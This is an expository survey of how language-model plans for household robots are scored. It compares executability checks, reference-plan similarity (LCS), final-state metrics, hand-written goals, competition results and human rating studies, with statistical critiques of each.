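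A task can also be defined by how it breaks down into parts. In hierarchical planning, a problem comes with approved recipes. "Make breakfast" might break down into making toast and making coffee, each with its own recipes, and a plan counts only if the recipes could have produced it. *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* (Behnke, Höller and Biundo, 2015) proves that checking whether they could have is NP-complete, so an efficient method that works for every such problem is unlikely to exist. The check remains NP-complete even when the plan is given as a sequence of steps already known to be executable.

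The steps of different recipes can be mixed together. If the plan has the character walk to the counter four times, the checker has to work out which walks belong to the toast and which to the coffee, and the number of combinations can grow very quickly. When every recipe puts its parts in a fixed order, the problem is like parsing a sentence with a grammar, and a program can solve it in polynomial time.

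This matters if people care about the method as well as the result. For ordinary goals about the final state, Behnke and colleagues confirm that checking a plan takes only polynomial time. Sometimes checking executability takes more computation than checking the goal. Howey and colleagues extended VAL to actions with continuous effects, such as draining a battery whose charge must never fall below a minimum. To check such a plan, VAL may have to find where a curve crosses zero, because looking only at the start and end of an action could miss a dip in between. In their definitions, the battery condition is part of executability, and the goal is only a test of the final state.

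### Tests for code, people for household plans

Zelikman and colleagues used input-output tests to score the Python programs that Parsel wrote. Parsel solved 25.5% of a set of competition problems, compared with 14.5% for the best earlier result. When Parsel wrote household plans, they checked only that the plans ran, and then paid people to compare them.

They used people because realistic tasks have many valid solutions, but programming problems do too. Two programs that sort a list can pass the same tests with hardly a line in common. The Python programs could be tested because somebody had written down what they should output, which nobody had done for how the house should look after "Paint ceiling". Zelikman and colleagues come close to this point when they suggest adding constraints on how objects are related after a plan has run.

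Tests are not perfect specifications either. A program can pass every test and still fail on an untested input, and when Parsel's language model wrote its own tests, some could be wrong. Still, tests seem to specify a task better than prose does. One Parsel researcher with experience in programming contests wrote Parsel programs by hand for ten problems. The researcher found that adding tests was one of the most effective ways to get a working solution, and preferred it to clarifying the descriptions.

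For most household tasks, then, correctness is harder to check than executability because it takes more work to specify. VirtualHome's developers had to write executability rules for only a few dozen actions, and those rules serve all 292 task names in the dataset. Some of the rules are debatable, such as the one against opening a door that is already open. Goals, however, have to be written separately for each task. Li and colleagues did this by hand, so it is possible, at least for tasks with a result that the simulator can represent.

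Howey and colleagues ran into the same limit in 2004 while working on planning for space operations. Some goals could not be expressed in any planning language because they were ambiguous, political, secret or likely to change. They advised letting people plan and using VAL to check that the plans were at least executable.

A language model could write the goals instead, but somebody then has to check them. *TaskGround* automatically rejects a goal if it uses an unknown condition, repeats another goal, is already true at the start or refers to an object that doesn't exist. A goal can pass all of these checks and still be wrong, just as a plan can be executable and still not do the task. In *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for translating English descriptions of planning problems into PDDL, GPT-4o's translations looked valid 94.4% of the time but were correct 24.8% of the time.

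Newer models are much better at related translation tasks. In *Bridging LLM Planning Agents and Formal Methods* (2025), GPT-5 translated plans into a form that a verification program could check, and the resulting verdicts on whether the plans were valid were correct 95.89% of the time, compared with about 52% for GPT-4o. A few of GPT-5's translations passed verification without fully capturing what the plan was meant to do. These benchmarks use problems with known answers, so researchers can tell when a translation is wrong. With "Entertain", a model would have to choose the goal itself, and the person who typed the request would have to judge that choice.

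## What can a machine measure in place of correctness?

For most household tasks, researchers had no written goal but did have plans written by people. The automatic scores that take the least work compare a model's plan with one of these reference plans, either step by step or by the state of the house after each plan is carried out. Other benchmarks use goals written by hand, and some give partial credit to plans that don't fully meet them.

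### Similarity to a reference plan

Huang and colleagues paid for human judgments only of their main methods, because they considered human evaluation unscalable. For everything else they used Puig and colleagues' normalised LCS. If $\pi$ is the model's plan, $R$ is the set of reference plans for the task, and $|\pi|$ is the number of steps in $\pi$, the score is

$$\max_{r \in R} \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(\pi, r)}{\max(|\pi|, |r|)}$$

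A program finds the LCS by filling in a table. Let $L(i, j)$ be the length of the LCS of the first $i$ steps of one plan and the first $j$ steps of the other, with $L = 0$ when $i$ or $j$ is zero. If step $i$ of the first plan is the same as step $j$ of the second, then

$$L(i, j) = L(i-1, j-1) + 1,$$

and otherwise $L(i, j)$ is the larger of $L(i-1, j)$ and $L(i, j-1)$. Two ten-step plans need a table of 100 entries, so the computation costs almost nothing.

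Suppose the task is "Watch TV" and the reference plan is: walk to TV, switch on TV, walk to sofa, sit on sofa, watch TV. Here is how some other plans would score in an ordinary living room with the remote control on the sofa:

| Plan | Shared steps | Longer plan | Score | Is the TV on? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference plan without "switch on TV" | 4 | 5 | 0.80 | no |
| Reference plan, after "walk to light, switch on light" | 5 | 7 | 0.71 | yes |
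| Walk to sofa, sit on sofa, grab remote, switch on TV, watch TV | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | yes |
| Reference plan with "couch" in place of "sofa" | 3 | 5 | 0.60 | yes |

The only plan that fails gets the highest score. It leaves out one step, and LCS gives every step the same weight, whether or not the task depends on it. The plan with the remote includes everything a person needs to do, but "switch on TV" comes after sitting down, so it can't be part of the longest shared series. (VirtualHome would reject this plan, because its character has to be next to the television to switch it on.)

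Human-written plans don't score well on this measure either. When Huang and colleagues compared plans that people wrote for the same task, the highest value they found was 0.489, so a score near 1 is not a sensible target. The score also depends on the number of reference plans, because the formula takes the best match. The full dataset has 128 reference plans for watching television but only one for most tasks. That one may also be poor, since human raters accepted only about two thirds of the reference plans.

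LCS catches some serious failures. GPT-2, whose executable plans were mostly copies of the example in its prompt, had an LCS of only 7.78%. Across the seven unmodified models in the study, the correlation between LCS and the share of favourable human verdicts is about 0.93, but it falls to about 0.65 when the three modified versions are included. One of these, a smaller GPT-3 trained on human-written programs, had the highest LCS at 34.08%, nearly twice that of the largest unmodified GPT-3. Yet raters judged its plans correct less often than that model's.

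The method that mapped GPT-3's steps onto permitted ones had a similar effect. LCS rose from 17.82% to 24.09%, while the share of favourable verdicts fell from 77.86% to 66.13%. Huang and colleagues attribute the rise in LCS to the mapped steps following VirtualHome's syntax, but their GPT-3 results don't support this, since LCS was still 24.31% when only the mapping was removed. Removing either of the other two components left LCS between 22.92% and 24.98%, so no single component accounts for the gain.

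LCS partly measures whether the model guessed which method the person had in mind. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues gave the models the worker's description of the activity as well as its name. Codex's LCS rose from 24.72% to 32.87%, while its executability stayed at 78.57%. A description such as "turn on light, grab a book, sit in chair" shows that this person turned on the light first, but it doesn't make reading a book any easier to plan.

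### Similarity of the final state

A plan's wording and order matter less if the program compares results. Gramopadhye and Szafir (2022), in *Generating Executable Action Plans with Environmentally-Aware Language Models*, ran the model's plan and a reference plan from the same starting scene and compared what each had changed. Let $N_p$ be the set of objects whose state the model's plan changed and $E_p$ the set of relations it changed, with $N_r$ and $E_r$ the same sets for the reference plan. Their score, which they call final graph correctness, is

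$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{|N_p \cap N_r|}{|N_p \cup N_r|} + \frac{|E_p \cap E_r|}{|E_p \cup E_r|}\right)$$

Each fraction is the number of changes that both plans made, divided by the number that at least one of them made. If a plan fails partway, the program uses the scene as it stood after the last step that worked.

This solves the problem with "couch" and "sofa", as long as both names map to the same object. It can also distinguish objects that share a name. One of Gramopadhye and Szafir's plans for "Open curtains" repeats the same steps for three different curtains. A plan that opened one curtain three times could have the same text, and LCS would score them the same.

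The measure works less well for the television task. If the character starts on its feet in the living room, the reference plan changes two objects (the television is now on and the character is sitting) and one relation (the character is now on the sofa). The plan with the remote changes the same two objects but three relations, because the remote has also moved from the sofa to the character's hand. It scores $(2/2 + 1/3)/2$, or 0.67. The copy that never switches on the television still scores higher, at $(1/2 + 1/1)/2$, or 0.75. If the graph also records that the character is next to the sofa, the two plans tie at 0.75. Their order therefore depends on how much detail the simulator stores, which is unrelated to the task.

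Gramopadhye and Szafir addressed Huang and colleagues' objection to a fixed starting state by using many starting states. Their version of the dataset has 6,201 different scenes for 1,374 plans, and for each of their 100 test tasks they drew a plan and a scene at random five times. This makes the result less dependent on one arbitrary scene. But VirtualHome prepares its scenes to suit the human-written plans, so if a plan uses another method, the objects it needs may be missing or in the wrong state.

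Their system, which takes the objects in the scene into account, scored 48.99% on this measure, compared with 33.31% for Huang and colleagues' method. This is a 47% increase, not the 147% improvement reported in the abstract. Both systems used a version of GPT-2 to write the plans.

The lower figure isn't much of an achievement, because a system that did almost nothing scored just as high. Plans from the smallest GPT-2 averaged 1.04 steps, and only 8.67% of the steps ran, yet the final-state score was 33.44%. This is probably because some reference plans change no object states, or no relations. A plan that does nothing then matches the reference on that half of the score, if the program counts two empty sets as identical (the formula gives 0/0). The LCS score did reflect the failure, at 0.19%.

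### Goals written by hand

The program can check a plan against a written goal without a reference plan. Li and colleagues wrote or adapted goals for 338 task instructions in VirtualHome and 100 tasks in BEHAVIOR, another household simulator. They scored execution and goal success separately. An earlier benchmark, LoTa-Bench, also scored plans automatically, but according to Li and colleagues, it covers only action sequences and does not sort errors into detailed types.

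A goal leaves open how to reach the result, and often which objects to use, so no collection of reference plans could cover every acceptable outcome. For example, one BEHAVIOR goal requires each apple to be in its own jar. Two apples and two jars allow two acceptable arrangements, which Li and colleagues call goal options, and five of each allow $5! = 120$. The average BEHAVIOR task has only 6.7 conditions but 4,164 goal options, although a few tasks with many interchangeable objects probably account for most of that average.

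Someone has to write the goals first, and the 338 VirtualHome instructions needed 801 conditions: 340 on the states of objects, 299 on relations and 162 on actions. These instructions cover only 26 task names, compared with 292 in the full ActivityPrograms dataset. Li and colleagues also had to build a symbolic simulator with 30 actions for BEHAVIOR, because it had no rules stating what each action requires and changes.

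Language models may be reducing the effort this work takes. *Embodied-BenchForge* (2026) describes an automated workflow that produces an instruction together with a starting state, a goal condition and a program that checks the final state. One of its tasks is to slice a tomato and put a slice on the countertop, which GPT-5.5 did in seven actions. However, it is easier to write a goal for a task designed to have one than for a request such as "Entertain".

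A written goal can also require more than the request did. The BEHAVIOR goal for "cleaning sneakers" includes having the shoes on the floor. When Li and colleagues asked models to infer the goal, every model they tested left this condition out. They treat the omission as a failure to make physical relations explicit. That is fair if the task was supposed to include putting the shoes back, but most people who ask for clean sneakers would not object to finding them on a shelf. The "serve a meal" example is more convincing, because the models put the chicken on the table when the goal requires it to be on a plate.

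Other requirements are hard to express. In Li and colleagues' system, a goal can list actions in order, followed by conditions on the state of the house. A goal such as keeping the cats out of a room would need the operators "globally" and "until", which they did not implement.

### How far execution and goal success differ

The most useful recent scores come from a competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, which used Li and colleagues' framework. Bao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS 2025 Foundation Models Meet Embodied Agents Challenge*, report the results of the four prize-winning teams and of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model that they tested without extra training:

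| System | VirtualHome: plan runs | VirtualHome: goal reached | BEHAVIOR: plan runs | BEHAVIOR: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.9% | 67.6% | 80.0% | 72.0% |
| nju-lamda12 | 84.9% | 73.5% | 91.0% | 81.0% |
| CtrlAct | 83.6% | 71.6% | 96.0% | 85.0% |
| SingaX | 92.0% | 81.9% | 91.0% | 85.0% |
| AxisTilted2 | 94.3% | 82.6% | 99.0% | 98.0% |

In VirtualHome, the share of plans that ran to the end was 10 to 14 percentage points higher than the share that reached the goal for all five systems. Even for the winner, at least one in nine plans ran to the end without reaching the goal. This is a minimum because the framework can apparently count a plan as successful when it doesn't fully run. In Li and colleagues' results, one model reached the goal in 44.9% of tasks, but only 44.3% of its plans ran fully. In BEHAVIOR, the winner had almost no gap. The organisers have limited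 the 2026 round to VirtualHome, according to Embodied Agent Interface's *EAI Challenge @ CVPR 2026*.

The winning team reached these scores by using the checker to produce training data. A model such as GPT-5-mini wrote an answer, the competition's evaluation program listed the errors, and the model revised its answer, up to eight times. The team then trained smaller models on the corrected answers. One with only 0.6 billion parameters reached the goal in 98% of the BEHAVIOR tasks. The final test used hidden tasks, so memorised answers can't explain the result. But Bao and colleagues credit the method with absorbing "the evaluator's implicit criteria", which include any mistakes or arbitrary choices in the goals. A very high score is good evidence that the plans meet the written conditions, but weaker evidence that they would satisfy the people who made the requests.

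The scores in the table also don't reflect how hard it is to work out the task, because systems in this part of the competition were given the formal goal along with the starting state. In a separate part, systems had to infer the goal from an instruction, and the organisers compared each answer with their own using F1, which combines the share of proposed conditions that were right with the share of right conditions that were proposed. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.4% in BEHAVIOR and 37.8% in VirtualHome, while the winner scored 99.6% and 65.4%.

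Some of these errors are matters of convention. The third-placed team, CtrlAct, found that "wash clothes" did not always mean that the clothes must end up clean, and added rules to its prompts for such cases. A system can therefore lose points by requiring clean clothes, even though most people would expect washing to clean them.

Scores are lower when the conditions are hidden from the planner. *TaskGround* gave GPT-5 a household request and a description of the whole scene. In VirtualHome, GPT-5 succeeded on 45.5% of the benchmark's goal tasks and 26.0% of its process tasks. The competition used different tasks, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from having to infer the goal.

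Xu and colleagues' 2026 scores on Li and colleagues' original VirtualHome tasks come from two much weaker models, each with 7 billion parameters. The models reached the goal in 14.43% and 32.46% of tasks, only 3 to 5 percentage points below their execution rates. The gap is small because so few plans ran. Of the plans that ran, at least 18% and 13% missed the goal, similar to the figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the competition winner.

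Taking a vote among five plans raised goal success to 32.59% and 35.74%. For the weaker model, it cut the share of answers that the program couldn't parse from 8.85% to 0.74%. But the share of plans with missing steps rose from 51.80% to 58.52%, so the vote mostly corrected the format.

### What reaching the goal says about the planner

Even when a goal condition is sound, success can be weak evidence of ability. Chen and Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Task Success for Embodied LLM Agents*, show this with ALFWorld, a set of text games about household tasks. A typical task is to clean a bowl and put it in a cabinet. Trained language models complete about 90% of the games, and researchers often take this as evidence that the models act on what they observe.

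Chen and Chen wrote a short script that searches cupboards and shelves for the object it needs, in a fixed order based on where such objects usually were in the training games. At each stop it checks only whether the object is there. Once it has the object, it follows a fixed routine for the type of task. The script reached the goal in all 134 test games, compared with 90.3% for the expert program that comes with the benchmark.

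The script doesn't need the description of the room, because the game lists the permitted actions at every step, and "take bowl 1 from cabinet 4" is on the list only when the bowl is in that cabinet. Chen and Chen then removed all the descriptions from the input of a trained model with 7 billion parameters. Its success rate fell from 91.8% to 74.6%, which means that much of its performance didn't depend on the descriptions.

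The script's plans are still correct, because the bowl ends up clean and in the cabinet, as the task required. But the same planner could fail in a less predictable house. When Chen and Chen made 30% of the script's attempts to handle objects fail without notice, its success rate fell to 33.6%, because it never checked whether an action had worked. A version that repeated failed actions returned to 100%. The simulators in the NeurIPS competition would not have exposed this problem, since every valid action in them succeeds.

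### Partial credit

A plan that nearly worked can get partial credit for the steps that ran. Gramopadhye and Szafir report executability as the percentage of steps completed before a plan fails. The four-step plan for putting away groceries scores 75% on this measure, even though it moves no groceries.

Counting the goal conditions that hold at the end is more informative. BEHAVIOR's organisers rank robot control systems by such a measure, which they call the Q-score. As BEHAVIOR's *Challenge Leaderboard* explains, the program computes the fraction of the goal that the robot has completed, using whichever acceptable version of the goal fits best:

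$$Q = \max_{g} \frac{\text{number of conditions in } g \text{ that hold}}{\text{number of conditions in } g}$$

Here $g$ ranges over the goal options. If the goal is to put two apples in separate jars and the robot puts both in the same jar, one of the two conditions holds under either option, so $Q$ is 0.5.

The organisers consider the Q-score a smoother and more reliable way to compare systems than a success rate, and it does reflect progress on long tasks that no system can finish. But a robot that completes half of its tasks and does nothing on the rest has the same average as one that half-finishes every task, and most people would prefer the first. The score also gives every part of a goal equal weight. If the goal for breakfast is a plate, a cup and a fork on the table and a cooked egg, a robot that only lays the table gets 0.75. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026),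 which tests a robot system on 100 BEHAVIOR tasks, therefore reports three figures: the Q-score, the rate of complete success, and the number of tasks completed at least once in ten attempts.

Other measures describe how a plan goes wrong. Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAPA*, measure whether one mistake leads to others. Let $e_t$ be 1 if step $t$ is an error and 0 if it isn't. Their error propagation rate for steps $k$ apart is

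$$\mathrm{EPR}_k = \Pr(e_{t+k} = 1 \mid e_t = 1) - \Pr(e_{t+k} = 1 \mid e_t = 0)$$

A value of 0.4 for $k = 3$ means that an error is 40 percentage points more likely three steps after a mistake than three steps after a correct step. This could help separate a planner that recovers from one that doesn't, even if both have the same success rate. The measure doesn't show that the first mistake caused the later ones, since hard tasks produce more errors throughout. Like LCS, it can also penalize a planner for taking another valid route, because a step counts as wrong if it breaks a constraint of the task or departs from the reference plan. Such a planner can be marked as making a long series of errors.

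*SIMMER* (2026) tested six models on 100 cooking tasks and separated immediate failures, which stop a step from running, from latent failures, which let the plan continue without an error message but spoil the result or make it unsafe. Depending on the model, 66–99% of plans had an immediate failure and 29–52% had a latent one. On average, 7.2% of plans had neither. In 20–45% of plans, at least one failure was irreversible. An executability check finds only the immediate failures. A goal condition would find a latent failure only if its author had thought to rule out that particular result.

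A household robot's plan can put the groceries in the fridge but leave the door open. Raman and colleagues' repaired plan did this in 2022, and *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports the same lapse in a far stronger model, which tended to focus on the current step and lose track of other things it had changed. Both outcomes would satisfy a goal that only requires the groceries to be in the fridge. The paper proposes that future benchmarks state tasks as people naturally would and score how useful the outcome is, without a fixed goal state. Its research team built a prototype but lists reliable judging among the unsolved problems.

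## What did people say when asked whether a plan works?

In 2018, Puig and colleagues sampled 100 of the programs that people had written for VirtualHome and asked five Mechanical Turk workers to rate how complete each one was. The workers judged 64% of the programs complete, 28% to be missing minor steps and 8% to be missing crucial ones. The researchers give walking to a chair before sitting in it as an example of a minor step, and filling a glass before drinking from it as an example of a crucial one.

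These two gaps probably matter the other way round in the simulator. VirtualHome stops the program if the character tries to sit in a chair it hasn't walked to, but drinking from an empty glass may run without an error as long as the character is holding the glass. People mind the missing walk less, because anyone told to sit down will walk to the chair first. A reader who forgives minor gaps would accept 92% of the programs, and one who wants every step would accept 64%.

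Puig and colleagues also had workers watch plans instead of reading them. Their trained network turned written descriptions into programs, which the simulator animated. The researchers picked ten programs from each of four bands of similarity to the reference program, and five workers judged each animation against its description. The workers' scores broadly rose with similarity. Some near-perfect programs still got low marks, possibly because the animation was poor, as in one example where the character sits on the toilet fully clothed. The lowest band started at a similarity of 0.5. Programs that different people wrote for making coffee have an average similarity of 0.26 to each other, so the test missed the range where many good alternative plans would fall.

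### A yes or no for every plan

Huang and colleagues had ten annotators read the plans for all 88 test tasks and answer yes or no to whether the steps could complete the task. The researchers shuffled the plans, hid which model or person had written each one, and told the annotators in the instructions that there was no correct answer.

| Source of plans | "Yes" answers | Executable |
|---|---|---|
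| GPT-3 175B, in its own words | 77.86% | 7.79% |
| People, in VirtualHome's syntax | 70.05% | 100.00% |
| GPT-3 175B, mapped to permitted steps | 66.13% | 73.05% |

Mapping GPT-3's phrases onto permitted steps made about nine times as many plans executable but lowered approval by nearly 12 points. Huang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between executability and correctness.

Part of the loss from mapping plans to permitted steps is real. The nearest permitted step can be a poor match, which may be why a plan for "Pick up toys" ended with washing a toy. The mapped plans were also shorter.

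Some of the drop, though, may come from the language the plans are written in. Plans that people wrote in VirtualHome's syntax scored eight points below GPT-3's prose. VirtualHome lacks the actions for some of the tasks, and some of the writers were careless. One person's plan for changing the sheets ends with holding a pillow. Readers also probably notice a missing step more easily in a program that spells out every step than in ordinary prose, where they fill the gap without thinking.

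The people were writing for a robot with a fixed list of actions, while GPT-3 was writing for a reader, so the table doesn't show that GPT-3 planned better than people. It is fairer to compare the mapped plans with the human ones, because both use the same vocabulary, and they differ by only four points. A rate near 70% measured on 88 tasks can have a standard error of about 5 points from the choice of tasks alone, so a four-point gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

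### Requiring both at once

Huang and colleagues also used a combined measure, which counts a plan only if it is executable and at least 70% of the annotators said yes. Human-written plans scored 65.91%, or 58 of the 88. All 88 ran, so the other 30 failed because too few annotators approved of them. Only 7.79% of GPT-3's unmapped plans ran, so they could not have scored higher than that even if every annotator had approved of every plan.

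This is closer to what a robot's owner would want to know than either separate score. The human result is also a more sensible target than 100%, because it shows roughly how well a person can do with VirtualHome's actions and these task names.

The cut-off is arbitrary, however, and it is noisy for plans near the line. Suppose that 70% of all possible annotators would approve of some plan. With ten annotators, seven must say yes, and the chance of that is

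$$\sum_{k=7}^{10} \binom{10}{k}\, 0.7^k\, 0.3^{10-k} \approx 0.65.$$

So about a third of the time, a different ten people would have judged that the same plan fails. A plan also gets no credit on this measure if it does the whole job and then breaks a rule, for example by trying to close a fridge that is already closed.

### The same method with different raters

In their first study, Raman and colleagues had four experimenters mark plans for the same 88 tasks as correct or incorrect. The introduction gives the correctness of the repaired plans as 20–21%, less than a third of the figure for GPT-3's mapped plans in the earlier study. The 20–21% range is almost certainly a mistake, because the results give 30.11% to 41.76% for the repaired plans, and their LCS scores are 20% to 22%.

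Raman and colleagues report correctness both for the whole plan, whether or not VirtualHome can run it, and for only the part before it stops being executable. Huang and colleagues' method scored 46.12% on the first measure and 36.08% on the second. Plans repaired with an explanation of each error scored 41.76% on both, presumably because nearly all of them ran to the end. Repair therefore appeared to lower correctness when whole plans were judged, but to raise it when only the executable part counted.

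Even 46.12% is 20 points below what the ten annotators gave the same method. *CAPE*, the follow-up study, produced a different figure. For it, Raman and colleagues hired five raters per plan through Prolific, another marketplace for small paid jobs, and showed them each plan only as far as it could run.

| Study | Raters | Part of the plan judged | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | ten annotators | all of it | 66.13% |
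| Raman and colleagues, first study | four experimenters | all of it | 46.12% |
| Raman and colleagues, first study | four experimenters | up to the first failure | 36.08% |
| Raman and colleagues, *CAPE* | five Prolific workers per plan | up to the first failure | 38.15% |

The ten-point fall between the second and third rows comes from the treatment of failed steps, since the method and the raters are the same. The 20-point fall between the first and second rows is harder to explain. Raman and colleagues used a different version of GPT-3, so the plans were different. Experimenters who work with VirtualHome every day may also be stricter than outside raters, since they know which steps a robot needs.

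Neither of the two later studies reports a score for human-written plans, so there is no way to tell whether the 46% reflects bad planning or strict marking. If the experimenters had approved only half of the human plans, strictness would explain much of the difference.

### How far raters agree

Both studies by Raman's group report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck. If $P$ is the chance that two raters give a plan the same verdict, and $P_e$ is the chance that they would do so by answering at random with the same overall share of yes answers, then

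$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}.$$

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agree. In the VirtualHome part of *CAPE*, kappa ranged from 0.33 to 0.51. For the version whose plans raters most often judged correct, 49.63% of verdicts were favourable and kappa was 0.39. The agreement expected by chance ($P_e$) was therefore about 0.50 and the actual agreement ($P$) about 0.70, so two raters disagreed on roughly three plans in ten.

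The four experimenters in the first study agreed more, with kappas from 0.55 to 0.94. A small team probably shares a standard, which raises agreement whether or not the standard is good. The highest kappa came from plans made with a new formula for mapping phrases to steps, and Raman and colleagues took it as a sign that the formula gave more consistently correct plans. The larger study, *CAPE*, doesn't support this, since adding the same formula to the version that explains errors lowered kappa from 0.45 to 0.35.

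Disagreement matters for how much the percentages can show. Every VirtualHome percentage in *CAPE* fits a total of 270 verdicts per method, or 54 plans with five raters each. Five verdicts on one plan overlap, so they carry less information than verdicts on five different plans. For $n$ plans with $r$ raters each and a share $p$ of favourable verdicts, the standard error is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\left(\kappa + \frac{1-\kappa}{r}\right)},$$

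which is about 5 points for the best version. Its lead of 11 points over Huang and colleagues' method is therefore decent but not conclusive evidence of better plans. Raman and colleagues also conclude that more specific error messages improve performance. For correctness, the three basic versions scored 41.11%, 42.22% and 42.59% as the messages became more specific. The whole increase comes to four verdicts out of 270, which is no evidence at all.

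The robot experiment provides even weaker evidence. The best version scored 50%, compared with 28.33% for SayCan, the planner that tests each action before choosing it. The abstract presents this as an improvement of 76.49%. With 12 plans and five raters, that is 30 favourable verdicts against 17. Kappa for the best version was 0.12, meaning two raters agreed about 56% of the time, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

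### Can a plan gain on one measure without losing on the other?

Executability and correctness can improve together, so the trade-off that Huang and colleagues found is not universal. In *CAPE*, the best version raised executability from 72.52% to 96.29% and correctness from 38.15% to 49.63%. But some of that joint gain comes from how the plans were shown to the raters. A plan that breaks off at its second step will rarely look correct, so anything that keeps plans running longer will tend to raise both scores.

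An executable plan can still be incorrect. With a perfect test of preconditions, all of SayCan's plans in VirtualHome were executable, but raters judged only 28.89% of them correct, fewer than for Huang and colleagues' method. Raman and colleagues explain that the test can lead SayCan away from the task. Suppose the next useful action is impossible until the character stands up. If the language model gives "stand up" a low probability, SayCan picks another permitted action with a higher probability, and may never get back to the task.

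On the real robot, four versions of the repair method produced nothing but executable plans. Their correctness still ranged from 23.33% to 50%.

### Judging the plan and the robot separately

SayCan did much better in its developers' own tests. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, gave it 101 instructions for a one-armed robot in an office kitchen, such as "Bring me a fruit". Three raters judged whether each plan could achieve the instruction, whether or not the robot carried it out. Three raters also watched the robot and judged whether it had done the task. Each judgment counted as a success if at least two of the three raters said yes.

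| Setting | Plan judged right | Robot did the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mock kitchen | 84% | 74% |
| Real kitchen | 81% | 60% |

The second column is stricter than executability in VirtualHome, because the robot had to finish the job in front of witnesses.

Scoring planning and execution separately shows where the failures come from. Moving to the real kitchen lowered the planning score by 3 points and the execution score by 14, so the trouble was mostly in the robot's movements. The difference was even larger when Ahn and colleagues added drawers. Raters approved the plans for all 21 requests, but the robot completed only 33% of the tasks because its drawer skills failed when it had to use several in a row. Someone who saw only the final result might have tried to fix the language model instead of the drawer skills.

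Whether a plan is right also depends on the robot's starting state. One group of 11 instructions repeated requests such as "Put the coke on the counter" from different stages of completion. If the robot is already holding the can, a plan that begins by looking for one is wrong, even though its text would seem fine. Raters approved of 64% of SayCan's plans for this group, but only 18% when it planned without testing what the robot could do at that moment. People who judge a plan from its text and a task name have to imagine the starting state, and they tend to imagine one that suits the plan.

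The gap between 84% here and 28.89% in *CAPE* is weak evidence about SayCan itself. Ahn and colleagues used a larger language model and a kitchen with 15 objects and 5 locations. In *CAPE*'s VirtualHome tests, SayCan had to choose among tens of thousands of actions for tasks as vague as "Entertain". The scoring rule also affects the percentage. A plan that 70% of people would approve of counts for 0.70 in an average of all verdicts, but has a 78% chance of passing a two-out-of-three vote.

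Even the ranking of the methods depends on the setting. Ahn and colleagues compared SayCan with a planner that works much like Huang and colleagues' mapping, and SayCan scored 84% to the planner's 74%. In *CAPE*, SayCan scored 9 points lower than Huang and colleagues' method in the VirtualHome tests but higher on the study's robot. The most likely reason is that SayCan tests every action, which works well for a robot with a short list of skills but badly for one with a very long list.

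### What a yes or no leaves out

The instruction "there is no correct answer" was true, but it left each annotator to decide how good a plan had to be. Raman and colleagues give a repaired plan for "Get glass of milk" in which the character walks to the kitchen counter, opens the fridge, and finds and grabs the milk. The plan never mentions a glass. An annotator could reasonably say it works because the character has the milk and the rest is easy, or say it doesn't because nobody has poured anything.

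Whether a plan counts as working also depends on what the robot can do. When a person says they have spilled something and asks for help, SayCan finds a sponge, picks it up and brings it to them. Ahn and colleagues present this as a success, which is fair for a robot that can fetch things but can't wipe. Someone who expected the spill to be cleaned up would disagree.

Raters also fail to notice when a plan leaves out steps that seem obvious. Suppose a model answers "Go to sleep" with the single step "Go to bed". Most people would say the plan works, because the two phrases mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. A robot that took the step literally would walk to the bed and stand beside it. This error favours plans written in loose, idiomatic prose over plans that state each step, and it may have contributed to GPT-3's lead over the human writers.

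A yes-or-no answer also can't record side effects, so a plan that fetches the drink but knocks over a vase gets the same yes as one that only fetches the drink. When Ahn and colleagues collected recordings to train the robot's basic skills, they asked raters to flag those in which it had bumped into something or disturbed objects unrelated to the task, and they left those recordings out. Their question about finished plans included no such flags.

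Asking whether a plan works also doesn't distinguish between two plans that both work. For "Look at mirror", Huang and colleagues' method has the character walk to the bedroom, walk to the mirror, find it, turn to it and look at it. The repaired plan in Raman and colleagues' first study does all that and then has the character find, turn to and look at its face, its hair and a dress, for a total of 14 steps. Both plans should get a yes, although most people could easily say which one they would rather give to a robot.

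## How were rankings of accuracy and clarity collected, and what did they show?

Zelikman and colleagues collected 200 rankings of household plans to test Parsel, their system for writing programs in pieces. In 100 of them, people ranked plans by how accurately each did the task, and in the other 100 by how easy each was to understand. Each ranking compared two Parsel plans with one from a method based on Huang and colleagues' work. Parsel ranked higher in both surveys, but by a smaller margin on clarity than on accuracy.

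### How Parsel writes a household plan

Parsel starts from an outline in which each function has a name, a description in English and, usually, a constraint that the finished function must meet. Zelikman and colleagues give an outline for a small tidying job, which looks like this when shortened:

```
task_plan(): steps for putting a mug on the stall and bread on the desk
-> "executable"
    put_object_on(object, place): steps for putting an object in a place
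    "mug", "stall" -> "executable"
```

The indentation means that `task_plan` can use `put_object_on`. A header above the outline lists the actions VirtualHome allows and defines executability in words taken from Huang and colleagues. The code model gets this header before it writes each function.

Parsel works from the bottom of the outline up. The code model writes several versions of `put_object_on`, each a short piece of Python that returns a list of steps. Parsel runs a version with the mug and the stall as inputs, translates the steps into VirtualHome's syntax and checks whether they can be carried out. It keeps a version that passes. It then checks the whole plan by testing versions of `task_plan`, which can call the finished function once for the mug and once for the bread. If no version of `task_plan` passes, Parsel can have the model rewrite the smaller function.

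The constraints here require only that the steps run. A version of `put_object_on` that ignored the mug and walked to the bedroom would satisfy them. Zelikman and colleagues warn that Parsel treats any function that passes its constraints as correct, so whoever writes the constraints is responsible for them. Parsel also tries combinations in random order and stops at one that passes, so the search doesn't favor a good plan over a bad one that runs. The search can raise executability by itself, but it can't directly improve accuracy.

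### The two surveys

Each survey had 20 participants, recruited through Prolific, who ranked the plans for five tasks each. The tasks were a random selection for each person, and the three plans for a task appeared in random order:

- a baseline plan, from the method based on Huang and colleagues' work
- a Parsel plan shown as a plain list of steps
- a Parsel plan with the names of its functions as headings and the steps indented beneath them

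All three had passed the executability check. When Parsel had found more than one executable plan for a task, the plain and indented entries were different plans.

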